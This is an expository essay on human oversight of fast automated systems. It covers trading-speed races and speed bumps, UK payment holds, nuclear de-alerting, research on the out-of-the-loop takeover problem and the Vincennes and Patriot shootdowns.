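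Someone other than the rule's author should lead the review, and someone present must have the authority to change the rule or suspend the machine. Without that authority, the review can only produce a report. Each revised rule needs a named owner, an expiry date and the same checks as a new rule.

The interval between reviews determines how long a bad rule can do harm unnoticed. A shop that reviews its refunds every day can tolerate looser limits than one that reviews them every quarter. A missile battery may go years without firing in combat, so its crew has few real events to review and must rely on exercises and simulations, which include only the situations their designers thought of.

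## The case for slowing the machine down

A preset limit restricts what a machine can do but doesn't slow it down. People can also slow the machine down. Designers often make a machine fast only because doing so takes no extra effort, and they could choose a lower speed.

Suppose the online shop's refund program pays each refund an hour after approving it. Few customers would mind the wait. If the program starts approving £200 a second in mistaken refunds, staff have an hour to notice the growing queue and cancel it. If they do, the shop loses nothing, whereas under the £300 limit it could have paid out £9,000 before the manager arrived.

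A longer veto window can help more than a faster operator, as the earlier response-time example showed. Like a spending limit, a delay also works against faults that nobody foresaw, and it gives the operator time to consult a second source of information.

Delaying actions for human review doesn't help if nobody reviews them, and some actions can't wait. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest where speed is mainly a way to beat competitors, as it often is in share trading.

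### A race measured in microseconds

Trading firms post offers to buy or sell shares at stated prices. When the price of a closely related asset changes, such as that of a futures contract in Chicago, some of those offers are out of date. The firms that posted them rush to cancel, while other firms rush to trade at the old price. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest firm wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

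These races were hard to see because ordinary market data record only the messages that succeed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) used data that included failed messages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They covered shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies.

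The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- All of them were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

To apply the last condition, they added the fastest reaction they had observed from a trading firm, 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the time the exchange took to process and report the first message, typically about 150 microseconds. If the second message arrived within that total, its sender could not have known about the first. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

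Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's lead over the first loser was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, and averaged 79. A person takes nearly 3,000 times as long as that average to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. In about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. One share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

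The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that all the races together were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

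A firm that gains ten microseconds may win the £2, but hardly any investor benefits from a price that is correct ten microseconds sooner. Each firm has to keep buying faster equipment because its rivals do. If an exchange could slow them all equally, the market would lose very little.

### Removing the prize for being first

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Cramton, Budish and Shim, proposes that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one by one. The exchange would treat all the orders in a batch as simultaneous, and everyone who traded in the batch would get the same price.

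Suppose a firm is offering 100 shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.05. In continuous trading, the firm tries to cancel while three rivals try to buy. If all four are equally fast, the firm has a one-in-four chance of cancelling first. Otherwise it loses 5p a share, or £5. In a batch auction, if the news comes halfway through the 100-millisecond interval, the firm has 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty for a computer. Even if it fails, the rivals have to outbid one another. If each wants all 100 shares and they bid £10.05, £10.04 and £10.03, the price will be at least £10.04 and the firm will lose at most £1.

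A small advantage in speed is then almost worthless. A firm that is ten microseconds faster can use its lead only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, or one ten-thousandth of its length.

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by sending them through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre. The coil and the rest of the route add 350 microseconds, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*. Price data from other exchanges do not pass through the coil, so IEX's computers can update orders whose price follows the wider market before a fast trader can trade against them at the old price.

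Rival exchanges objected that the delay would force them to honour outdated prices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Beyond the Speed Bump* recounts that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, considered delays under a millisecond negligible. In September 2025 the SEC approved the same delay for an IEX options exchange. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued and lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The SEC had acknowledged that the design would directly benefit some firms over others.

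Neither system gives people time to judge a trade. In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, IEX co-founder Don Bollerman put the coil's delay at a thousandth of the blink of an eye. A tenth of a second, the interval between batch auctions, is less than half of a simple reaction time. The one-second auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) suggested in an earlier draft would give a person time to press a button, but not to work out whether a price made sense. Trading halts, which can last minutes, come closer to allowing that. Batch auctions and the IEX coil do show that whoever runs a market can slow every participant at once.

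### Holding a payment for four days

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allows British banks to delay a suspicious payment long enough to investigate it. The law concerns scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its own customer. It took effect on 30 October 2024 and applies to sterling payments within the United Kingdom.

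The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may then hold the payment while it contacts the customer or others, but no longer than necessary and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. If an order arrives on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide. It must normally tell the customer by the end of Tuesday about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer, which discourages careless holds.

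The delay gives time to the customer as well as the bank. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the purpose as breaking the fraudster's "spell". A customer rushed by a caller into moving their savings may reconsider after talking to someone else.

Recovering money after a payment has gone through works much less well. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the banks that sent the money recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. It also found that checks against scams had slowed some payments, mainly riskier ones, but found no clear evidence that people were using the UK's fast payment system less. However, the evaluation assessed other policies, chiefly a duty to reimburse victims, and did not measure the effect of the new holds.

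### Nuclear missiles on high alert

The United States and Russia each keep hundreds of nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. Petrov's deadline was set by a half-hour missile flight, but a missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten to fifteen minutes. Officers need part of that time to detect and assess an attack, and crews need part to carry out an order. A president who wanted to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them might therefore have ten minutes or less to decide.

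Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and other advocates of "de-alerting" wanted to make a quick launch physically impossible. The following times are rough because they depend on the missile and the number of crews.

| Arrangement | Time needed to prepare a launch | Time leaders have to judge a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on high alert | Minutes | About ten minutes or less |
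| A safety switch in each silo that only a visiting crew can reset | Hours | Hours |
| Warheads stored away from the missiles | Days or weeks | Days or more |

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the Minuteman II missiles due for retirement off alert, and crews disabled them at their silos. A 1994 agreement between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin not to aim missiles at each other's countries, by contrast, gave leaders almost no extra time, because crews could restore the targets so quickly.

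De-alerting removes the pressure to decide quickly, because de-alerted land-based missiles could not launch before the incoming warheads arrived, whatever the president decided. Retaliation would depend on the weapons that survived, mainly those on submarines at sea. A government could get much of the same benefit by keeping its missiles ready but abandoning any plan to launch them on warning, although other governments could not verify the change.

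Critics worry most about a crisis in which both sides hurry to put their missiles back on alert. If one side finished a day earlier, it might be tempted to attack while it was ahead. Advocates reply that the temptation is small when enough submarines would survive to retaliate, and that governments can choose methods of taking missiles off alert that both sides would need equally long to reverse. The reply is persuasive for countries with well-hidden submarines but less so for those whose weapons are mostly on land.

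### The rival who doesn't wait

The same worry is the main objection to slowing machines in general. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, explains it using a military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but if a person decides, the cycle still runs at a human pace. A rival who lets the machine decide could be orders of magnitude faster, so the human step could be a disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

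The article's best evidence comes from cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that cybersecurity researchers maintain, on the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that by the end of 2026 it will fall to an hour, and by 2028 to a minute. AI tools can now find a flaw and write a patch for it. On this view, a review that seemed prudent in 2020 can now cause a defender to lose, because an automated attack may get in while the patch is waiting for a reviewer.

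The article is more cautious about war, where mistakes kill people. But it points out that weapons have been taking over steps from people for forty years, and that some can now complete the whole sequence from targeting to firing. It also argues that reviewers throw away much of the machine's advantage if they redo its work, but may achieve little if they don't.

The Cipher Brief article accepts that people should make most defence decisions and that some reviewers catch mistakes the machine misses. It argues for autonomy only in contests where the difference in speed decides the result, so the practical problem is to identify those contests.

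### How much time the human step takes

Removing a person from a process saves only the time that person was taking. If the person took a share h of the total time, the process runs 1 / (1 − h) times as fast without them.

Suppose an AI tool writes a patch in five minutes, a person reviews it for 30 minutes, testing takes four hours, and installing it across a company takes three days. The review accounts for 30 of 4,595 minutes, so skipping it would shorten the process by less than 1%. The Zero Day Clock shows that attackers are getting faster, but not that human review is what delays defenders.

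The objection gets stronger as the other steps speed up. If testing took five minutes and installation ten, the review would take 30 of the 50 minutes, and skipping it would make the process two and a half times as fast. A company could use the time stamps on its last hundred patches to work out what share of the total time its own reviews take.

### Whether the first to act wins

In the London share races, the first message could take the whole prize. Many military tasks have a deadline instead. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, a ship that launched within 12 seconds had time for two attempts. Launching after one second instead of ten would have allowed a third only if the first two were over quickly enough.

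Acting first can also mean making a mistake sooner. Suppose a machine would carry out 100 acts, of which 95 are right and five are wrong. Human review misses one in ten chances to act, whether the act is right or wrong, and stops half of the remaining wrong acts. If the reviewer never rejects a right act, 85.5 right acts and 2.25 wrong ones remain on average. The review is worthwhile if a wrong act does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right act does good. A strike that might hit a bus full of civilians easily meets that condition, but a program that blocks suspicious emails probably doesn't.

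When a missed chance would let the enemy attack, the value of acting includes preventing the harm from that attack. To apply the calculation in a real field, people need to know how often a delay loses the chance, how often reviewers catch an error, and how much harm each kind of failure does.

### Whether rivals can share a pace

If two armies remove human approval to get ahead of each other, neither gains an advantage and both lose the chance to stop a mistake. They would be better off if both waited for human approval, but an army that waits alone may lose. This is a good argument for an agreement to do so, though it gives less reason to slow down without one.

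An exchange can enforce a common pace because every order must pass through its computers. Governments could let inspectors check that warheads are in storage. A drone's software is much harder to inspect, because an update could remove the human approval step overnight without changing how the drone looks. Criminal hackers will not join any agreement to slow down.

Even a binding rule may move the problem elsewhere. The hold law and the duty to reimburse scam victims both cover only payments within the United Kingdom. Frontier Economics reports that losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and says the reimbursement policy may have pushed some criminals abroad. Anyone relying on a common pace therefore needs to know who can detect a breach and how easily people can operate outside the rule.

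### Waiting only before irreversible acts

A defender who has to respond immediately may still be able to delay the actions that can't be undone. A security program could disconnect a computer at once and ask a person before erasing it. Some AI agent tools ask for approval before deleting files for the same reason. A drone could follow a truck while an officer decides whether to attack, so the army can wait without losing its chance to strike.

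This works only if the quick act leaves the other options available. Disconnecting a hospital's computer may delay treatment, and the truck may reach a crowded street while the drone follows it. No such compromise is possible with an interceptor, because firing it is both the urgent act and the irreversible one. Before relying on this approach, people need to test how long a reversal takes and how much harm occurs before it is complete.

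An army could settle much of this from its own records. Suppose it reviews 200 occasions on which drones found trucks. Finding, identifying and striking a truck took 40 minutes on average, including two minutes for approval. Four trucks escaped during those two minutes, and officers rejected strikes on seven trucks that turned out to be carrying civilians. Keeping the approval step would be an easy decision. If 60 trucks had escaped and the officers had caught no mistakes, the case for removing or redesigning the step would be much stronger. The army could not tell from these records whether the enemy also waits for human approval, but this matters less if the army loses few chances by waiting.

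## Can someone who has only been watching take over?

Whether people control a machine by watching it or by setting its limits, someone usually has to step in when it goes wrong. The shop's duty manager has to stop the refund program, and an Aegis officer has to turn the key back to red. Until then they may have done little but watch, sometimes for months. This can make them slower and worse at taking over, which is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It has several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

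### Why watching is poor preparation

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reported his experiments in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours looking at a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one small step each second. Now and then it took a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, although the task was no harder. Anyone who watches a radar screen or an AI coding agent for hours has a similar job.

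An alert supervisor may still not be ready to take over. Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, distinguishes detecting a failure from understanding the system's state. A waterworks operator may notice at once that the pressure is falling but not know which valves the computer has already closed, and so can't tell whether closing another would help.

People lose this awareness partly because they learn more by choosing than by watching. Someone who has driven to a friend's house can usually find it again, while a passenger who saw the same streets often can't. An operator watching a computer pick valves can follow every step without working out how the parts of the network affect one another, which they would have to do if they picked each valve themselves.

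Automation can also take away useful feedback or replace it with something easier to misread. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, that angle would have taken the aircraft down at only about 880 feet a minute. The cockpit panel showed both kinds of setting in the same window, with similar digits.

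Skills fade more slowly than attention, over months or years without practice. A short break can restore a tired operator's attention but not a lost skill, and a refresher course won't help a bored operator pay attention.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they regard people as slow and unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both jobs.

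Engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they expect the operator to check its decisions as it makes them. An operator who can't follow the calculation can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Machines also tend to fail when something unusual is happening, so an operator who takes over needs more skill than someone who controls the process by hand every day, but has had less practice. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they learned the work before the computer was installed, but later operators will not have learned to control the process by hand.

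The most reliable machines need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also noticed that some process operators chose to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Even if this argument is right, automation can still make a plant safer. Suppose that people running a process by hand make ten mistakes a year, each costing £1,000. If a machine fails only once a year, and poor takeover triples the cost of that failure to £3,000, the plant still saves £7,000 a year. But its owners would be wrong to count on the operator to prevent that one failure.

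### What happened when the expert system failed

Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out which cause mattered most in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their volunteers made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. The experiment compared five ways of sharing the work:

- The person decided alone.
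- The program made a recommendation and the person decided.
- The program decided, and acted if the person agreed.
- The program decided, and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The program decided and acted by itself.

The expert system then failed, and the volunteers had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had relied on it took longer to decide than those who had not, and low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions. The problem was worst after full automation and milder at the intermediate levels.

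The volunteers had mostly kept up with the basic facts, such as where things were, but had lost some of their understanding of what those facts meant for the decision. Inattention is therefore a weak explanation, since inattentive people would have missed the facts too. Skill decay is even weaker, because nobody loses a skill in one short session. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. If they were right, a supervisor can watch the screen constantly and still be slow to take over.

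Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in 1999 with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They split a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave each part to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people tried various combinations, and the automation sometimes failed.

While the computer worked, people performed best if it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had left the actions to it recovered worst. When the computer chose between options, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness, but their performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, perhaps because people spent time comparing the computer's options with their own.

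Awareness fell with automation in the 1995 experiment but rose in the 1999 experiment when the computer did the choosing. Automation may have helped in 1999 by freeing attention, which people with nothing else to do could use to understand the situation. Later experiments found that this benefit tends to disappear when people have a second task, and operators in most control rooms have many other tasks.

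### Eighteen experiments together

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. They found that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

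Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers compared rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which looks at the levels of automation two at a time. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is

τ = (pairs in which more automation scored higher − pairs in which it scored lower) / all pairs

Tau is +1 if every step up in automation raises the score and −1 if every step lowers it. The researchers counted a difference as a tie if it could easily be due to chance.

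| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These numbers measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large the differences were. Tau is −1 whether people take over in 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 seconds at three levels of automation or in 4, 10 and 30 seconds, as long as the differences are statistically reliable. A designer therefore can't use an average of −0.34 to work out how many seconds to add to a veto window. Among the nine experiments on takeover, five found worse performance with more automation, three found no clear difference, and one found an improvement.

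The effect was much stronger in experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that helps choose what to do. In those experiments, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if being able to take over matters.

This advice is plausible, and it fits the idea that people understand a situation better if they have to choose. But only two of the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of the line measured takeover after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The figure of −0.90 is therefore a weak basis for a rule, though it is a good reason to run more experiments.

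If the line is real, it is not the same as the line between in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision. Iron Dome's operator is in the loop but has still handed much of the choosing to the system.

### A test with nuclear plant crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through procedures with a computerised aid set to four degrees of automation.

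Each crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which one valve stuck open. The plant then developed another fault, such as a leak, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to close a second valve behind it quickly to avoid losing coolant. More automation didn't measurably change the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the meta-analysis predicted it would fall.

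Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the valve failed but the aid never did, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the aid to disappear or recommend a wrong step.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by the same two researchers who ran the plant study, argues that confusion over what counts as an automation failure has made such predictions hard to test. It reviews three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition. In real accidents, automation often does what its designers intended but acts on bad information. On a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed in 2009, a faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power, and it would not have mattered to a pilot whether the sensor or the throttle was at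 fault.

That is a good reply about accidents in general, but for a veto, the aid's behavior is what matters. When the valve stuck, the aid stopped because it couldn't continue to the next step of the procedure, whereas the Turkish Airlines throttle kept going. A supervisor with a veto has to catch machines that continue in the wrong direction as if nothing were wrong, and these are harder for an operator to handle than machines that stop.

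The two sides also disagree about whether the plant study measured situation awareness at all. After each session, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve mattered throughout the session, and that experienced operators keep a running memory of such things. Even so, a rating given after the session can't show what an operator knew in the seconds when a veto was possible.

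Eight crews is also a small sample. Suppose that the difference in response time between two levels of automation varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. With eight crews, an observed average difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 8 seconds in either direction. The researchers later added data from two more test scenarios, which gave them much greater statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or performance.

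The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this evidence deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning trusted the measured performance more because the crews' ratings could also reflect unfamiliarity with the new aid or a dislike of it.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents. They attribute 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents at least partly to crews who had lost awareness. This shows that professionals can lose awareness outside a laboratory, but not how often they do, because nobody counts the flights on which a crew took over smoothly.

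These objections reflect a deeper disagreement. Jamieson and Skraaning think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so no general law about levels of automation will predict how power plant operators perform. Their opponents think the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, and that training, displays and other tasks can make it more or less likely. A few studies that find no effect are then only weak evidence against it, but if the claim is compatible with any null result, it gives designers little to rely on. For now, it seems reasonable to expect that people will take over less well when a machine has been choosing the actions, but not to assume by how much.

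### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Driving studies do give times in seconds. In the research on visibility described earlier, drivers took about seven seconds on average to regain control. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 210 metres in that time, about 94 of them before the driver reacts at all. A log that records only the first touch of the wheel or brake would leave out the distance travelled after it, which is more than half of the total.

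Most takeover experiments use an urgent event, such as a blocked lane. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency and no time limit. The drivers took from about 2 seconds to nearly 26. They took longer if they had been reading. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, so some of that time was by choice. But a driver who takes ten seconds to check the mirrors and settle into the seat may be doing what a good takeover requires.

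In these experiments a signal also tells the driver when to act. A supervisor with a veto often has to notice the problem without a signal, because the machine hasn't detected its own mistake. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two in which the car's automation failed because of a wider fault in the system, such as bad information from a sensor. For failures that come without a signal, the published takeover times are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

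It is also uncertain how attentive drivers are in the meantime. With partial automation, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver must watch the road, which puts the driver on the loop. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from earlier research. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, while in others their workload stayed about the same as in manual driving.

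### Keeping people ready

The most studied remedy is to leave people part of the task. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, reported that this improved performance in a simulated control task in normal operation and after failures. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) included a condition in which a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots in this condition responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately than under manual control, so they kept some of the benefits of automation while still making the final decision.

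But the work that people keep has to involve some thought. In the 1999 experiment, carrying out actions helped people recover, while sharing the generation of options hindered them. A person who approves one recommendation after another may be busy without making any of the choices.

People can also take turns with the machine. An airline can ask pilots to fly some approaches by hand, and a plant can give each operator a period of manual control during the shift, as Bainbridge suggested. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation and how long it ran before control returned to the person. Longer automated periods left people more attention for a second task, while low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels improved awareness without improving performance,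 so a designer can't assume that better awareness will lead to better performance.

The benefit of taking turns also depends on what people hand over. They seem to adapt more easily when control of simple perceptual or manual steps passes back and forth than when control of tasks that require thinking does. At every handover, someone may misunderstand who is in control.

Better displays can address a different cause by showing the automation's current goal, the reason for it, and what is predicted to happen next. Several reviews have found that this information can improve awareness and recovery from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no such benefit when it compared the displays in its 18 experiments, but it had little power to detect one. Jamieson and Skraaning have also urged caution about displays, after their own simulator research. More information also takes longer to read, so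 a detailed explanation may help someone who has a minute to respond but hinder someone who has three seconds.

Rehearsing failures is promising because people often miss the first failure of a reliable machine and then catch later ones much more often. A plant could stage the first failure in a simulator, where it does no harm. None of the 18 experiments trained people this way, so the meta-analysis can't show how much of the takeover problem such training would remove. Drills also can't cover unforeseen faults, as Bainbridge recognised, and if they follow a fixed schedule, operators will mostly learn to be alert at those times.

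At best, these remedies make a watcher as ready as someone who has been doing the task all along. In the earlier response-time example, responding faster let operators make many more vetoes in time when they had several seconds, but almost no more in C-RAM's half-second window, which is too short for even a fully prepared operator to judge. With such a machine, training mainly helps people decide whether to switch it on and, after it has acted, whether to let it act again.

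### An experiment to settle the dispute

To find out whether professionals suffer from the lumberjack effect, researchers would need to make the aid itself fail without warning. Licensed crews could work in a full-scale plant simulator with one of two versions of the aid. The first would analyse the readings and leave the choice of action to the crew. The second would choose each step and carry it out unless the crew objected. After a long period of reliable operation, the aid would misread the state of the plant, so the first version would display a wrong diagnosis and the second would begin a wrong step.

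Two more groups would use the same two versions but face a stuck valve while the aid worked correctly. This comparison would show whether the two sides disagree because they have studied different kinds of failure. The researchers would record how long each crew took to notice the problem, take a correct action and stabilize the plant. They would also need to measure performance before the failure, which the 2020 plant study didn't do.

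Each crew could face only one failure, since the second would no longer surprise anyone. That makes the experiment expensive. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is

crews per group = 16 × (standard deviation / smallest difference that matters)²

If takeover times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and designers care about a difference of 8 seconds or more, each group needs 16 × (10 / 8)² = 25 crews, so four groups need 100. With that many crews, a measured difference close to zero would rule out a true difference of 8 seconds.

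A single simulator facility is unlikely to recruit 100 licensed crews, so several would have to share the work. Students would be easier to recruit, and *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalyses studies from the US nuclear regulator's test facility, including one with 71 students and another with 18 expert operators, to see whether they can stand in for professionals. But it compares their workload, and people under the same workload may still differ in how well they take over. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) also studied workload when they compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency. Adding a group of students to the larger experiment would show whether the earlier laboratory results apply to professionals.

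If the crews took over much more slowly when the aid had been choosing the steps, whichever kind of failure they faced, the lumberjack effect would have passed its hardest test. If they were slower only when the aid was wrong, Wickens and colleagues would be right about why the 2020 study found no effect. If none of the crew groups were slower but the students were much slower, designers should stop using experiments with students to decide how much automation a professional crew can supervise.

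## Do people with a veto stop the right attacks?

Crews in a simulator know that nobody will die if they take over badly. Air-defence crews have faced similar decisions in combat, and the inquiries into their worst mistakes record what the crews knew and how long they had to decide.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The flight to Dubai was 27 minutes late. The Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

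The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with the ship's Aegis data tapes. Only seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
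| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet | Reported a signal linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held fire, though he had planned to engage at 20 miles |
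| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles after Rogers turned the firing key |

The F-14 report came from "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends coded queries to aircraft and displays their replies. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the equipment kept reading replies from around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer never linked that reply to Flight 655, but several people had already heard "F-14".

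The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who passed air-tracking information to the commanders was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, and he repeatedly reported that it was descending, eventually shouting. His console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his own console. The four large screens in the control room showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude.

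Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number, 4474, to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The tapes partly support this explanation, showing that someone briefly called up 4474 and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. But the changed track number doesn't explain why a sailor with the right track on his console kept reporting a descent.

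Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. During that time one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. Even so, the adviser needed only a few seconds to read an altitude.

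Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. It also found that he might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

An automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have applied to Flight 655. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that it was an airliner, because it was climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes had better information.

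### About a minute at a Patriot battery

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had orders to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they shot down two friendly ones.

In March a battery in northern Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet, and the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. This icon showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no valid reply because the Tornado's IFF had failed, apparently without the airmen knowing. The battery fired and killed both airmen.

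The Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The UK Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one of those minutes to decide. Its board of inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

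The board also blamed the computer's settings. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews therefore had about a minute to discover a mistake that other people had made before the war.

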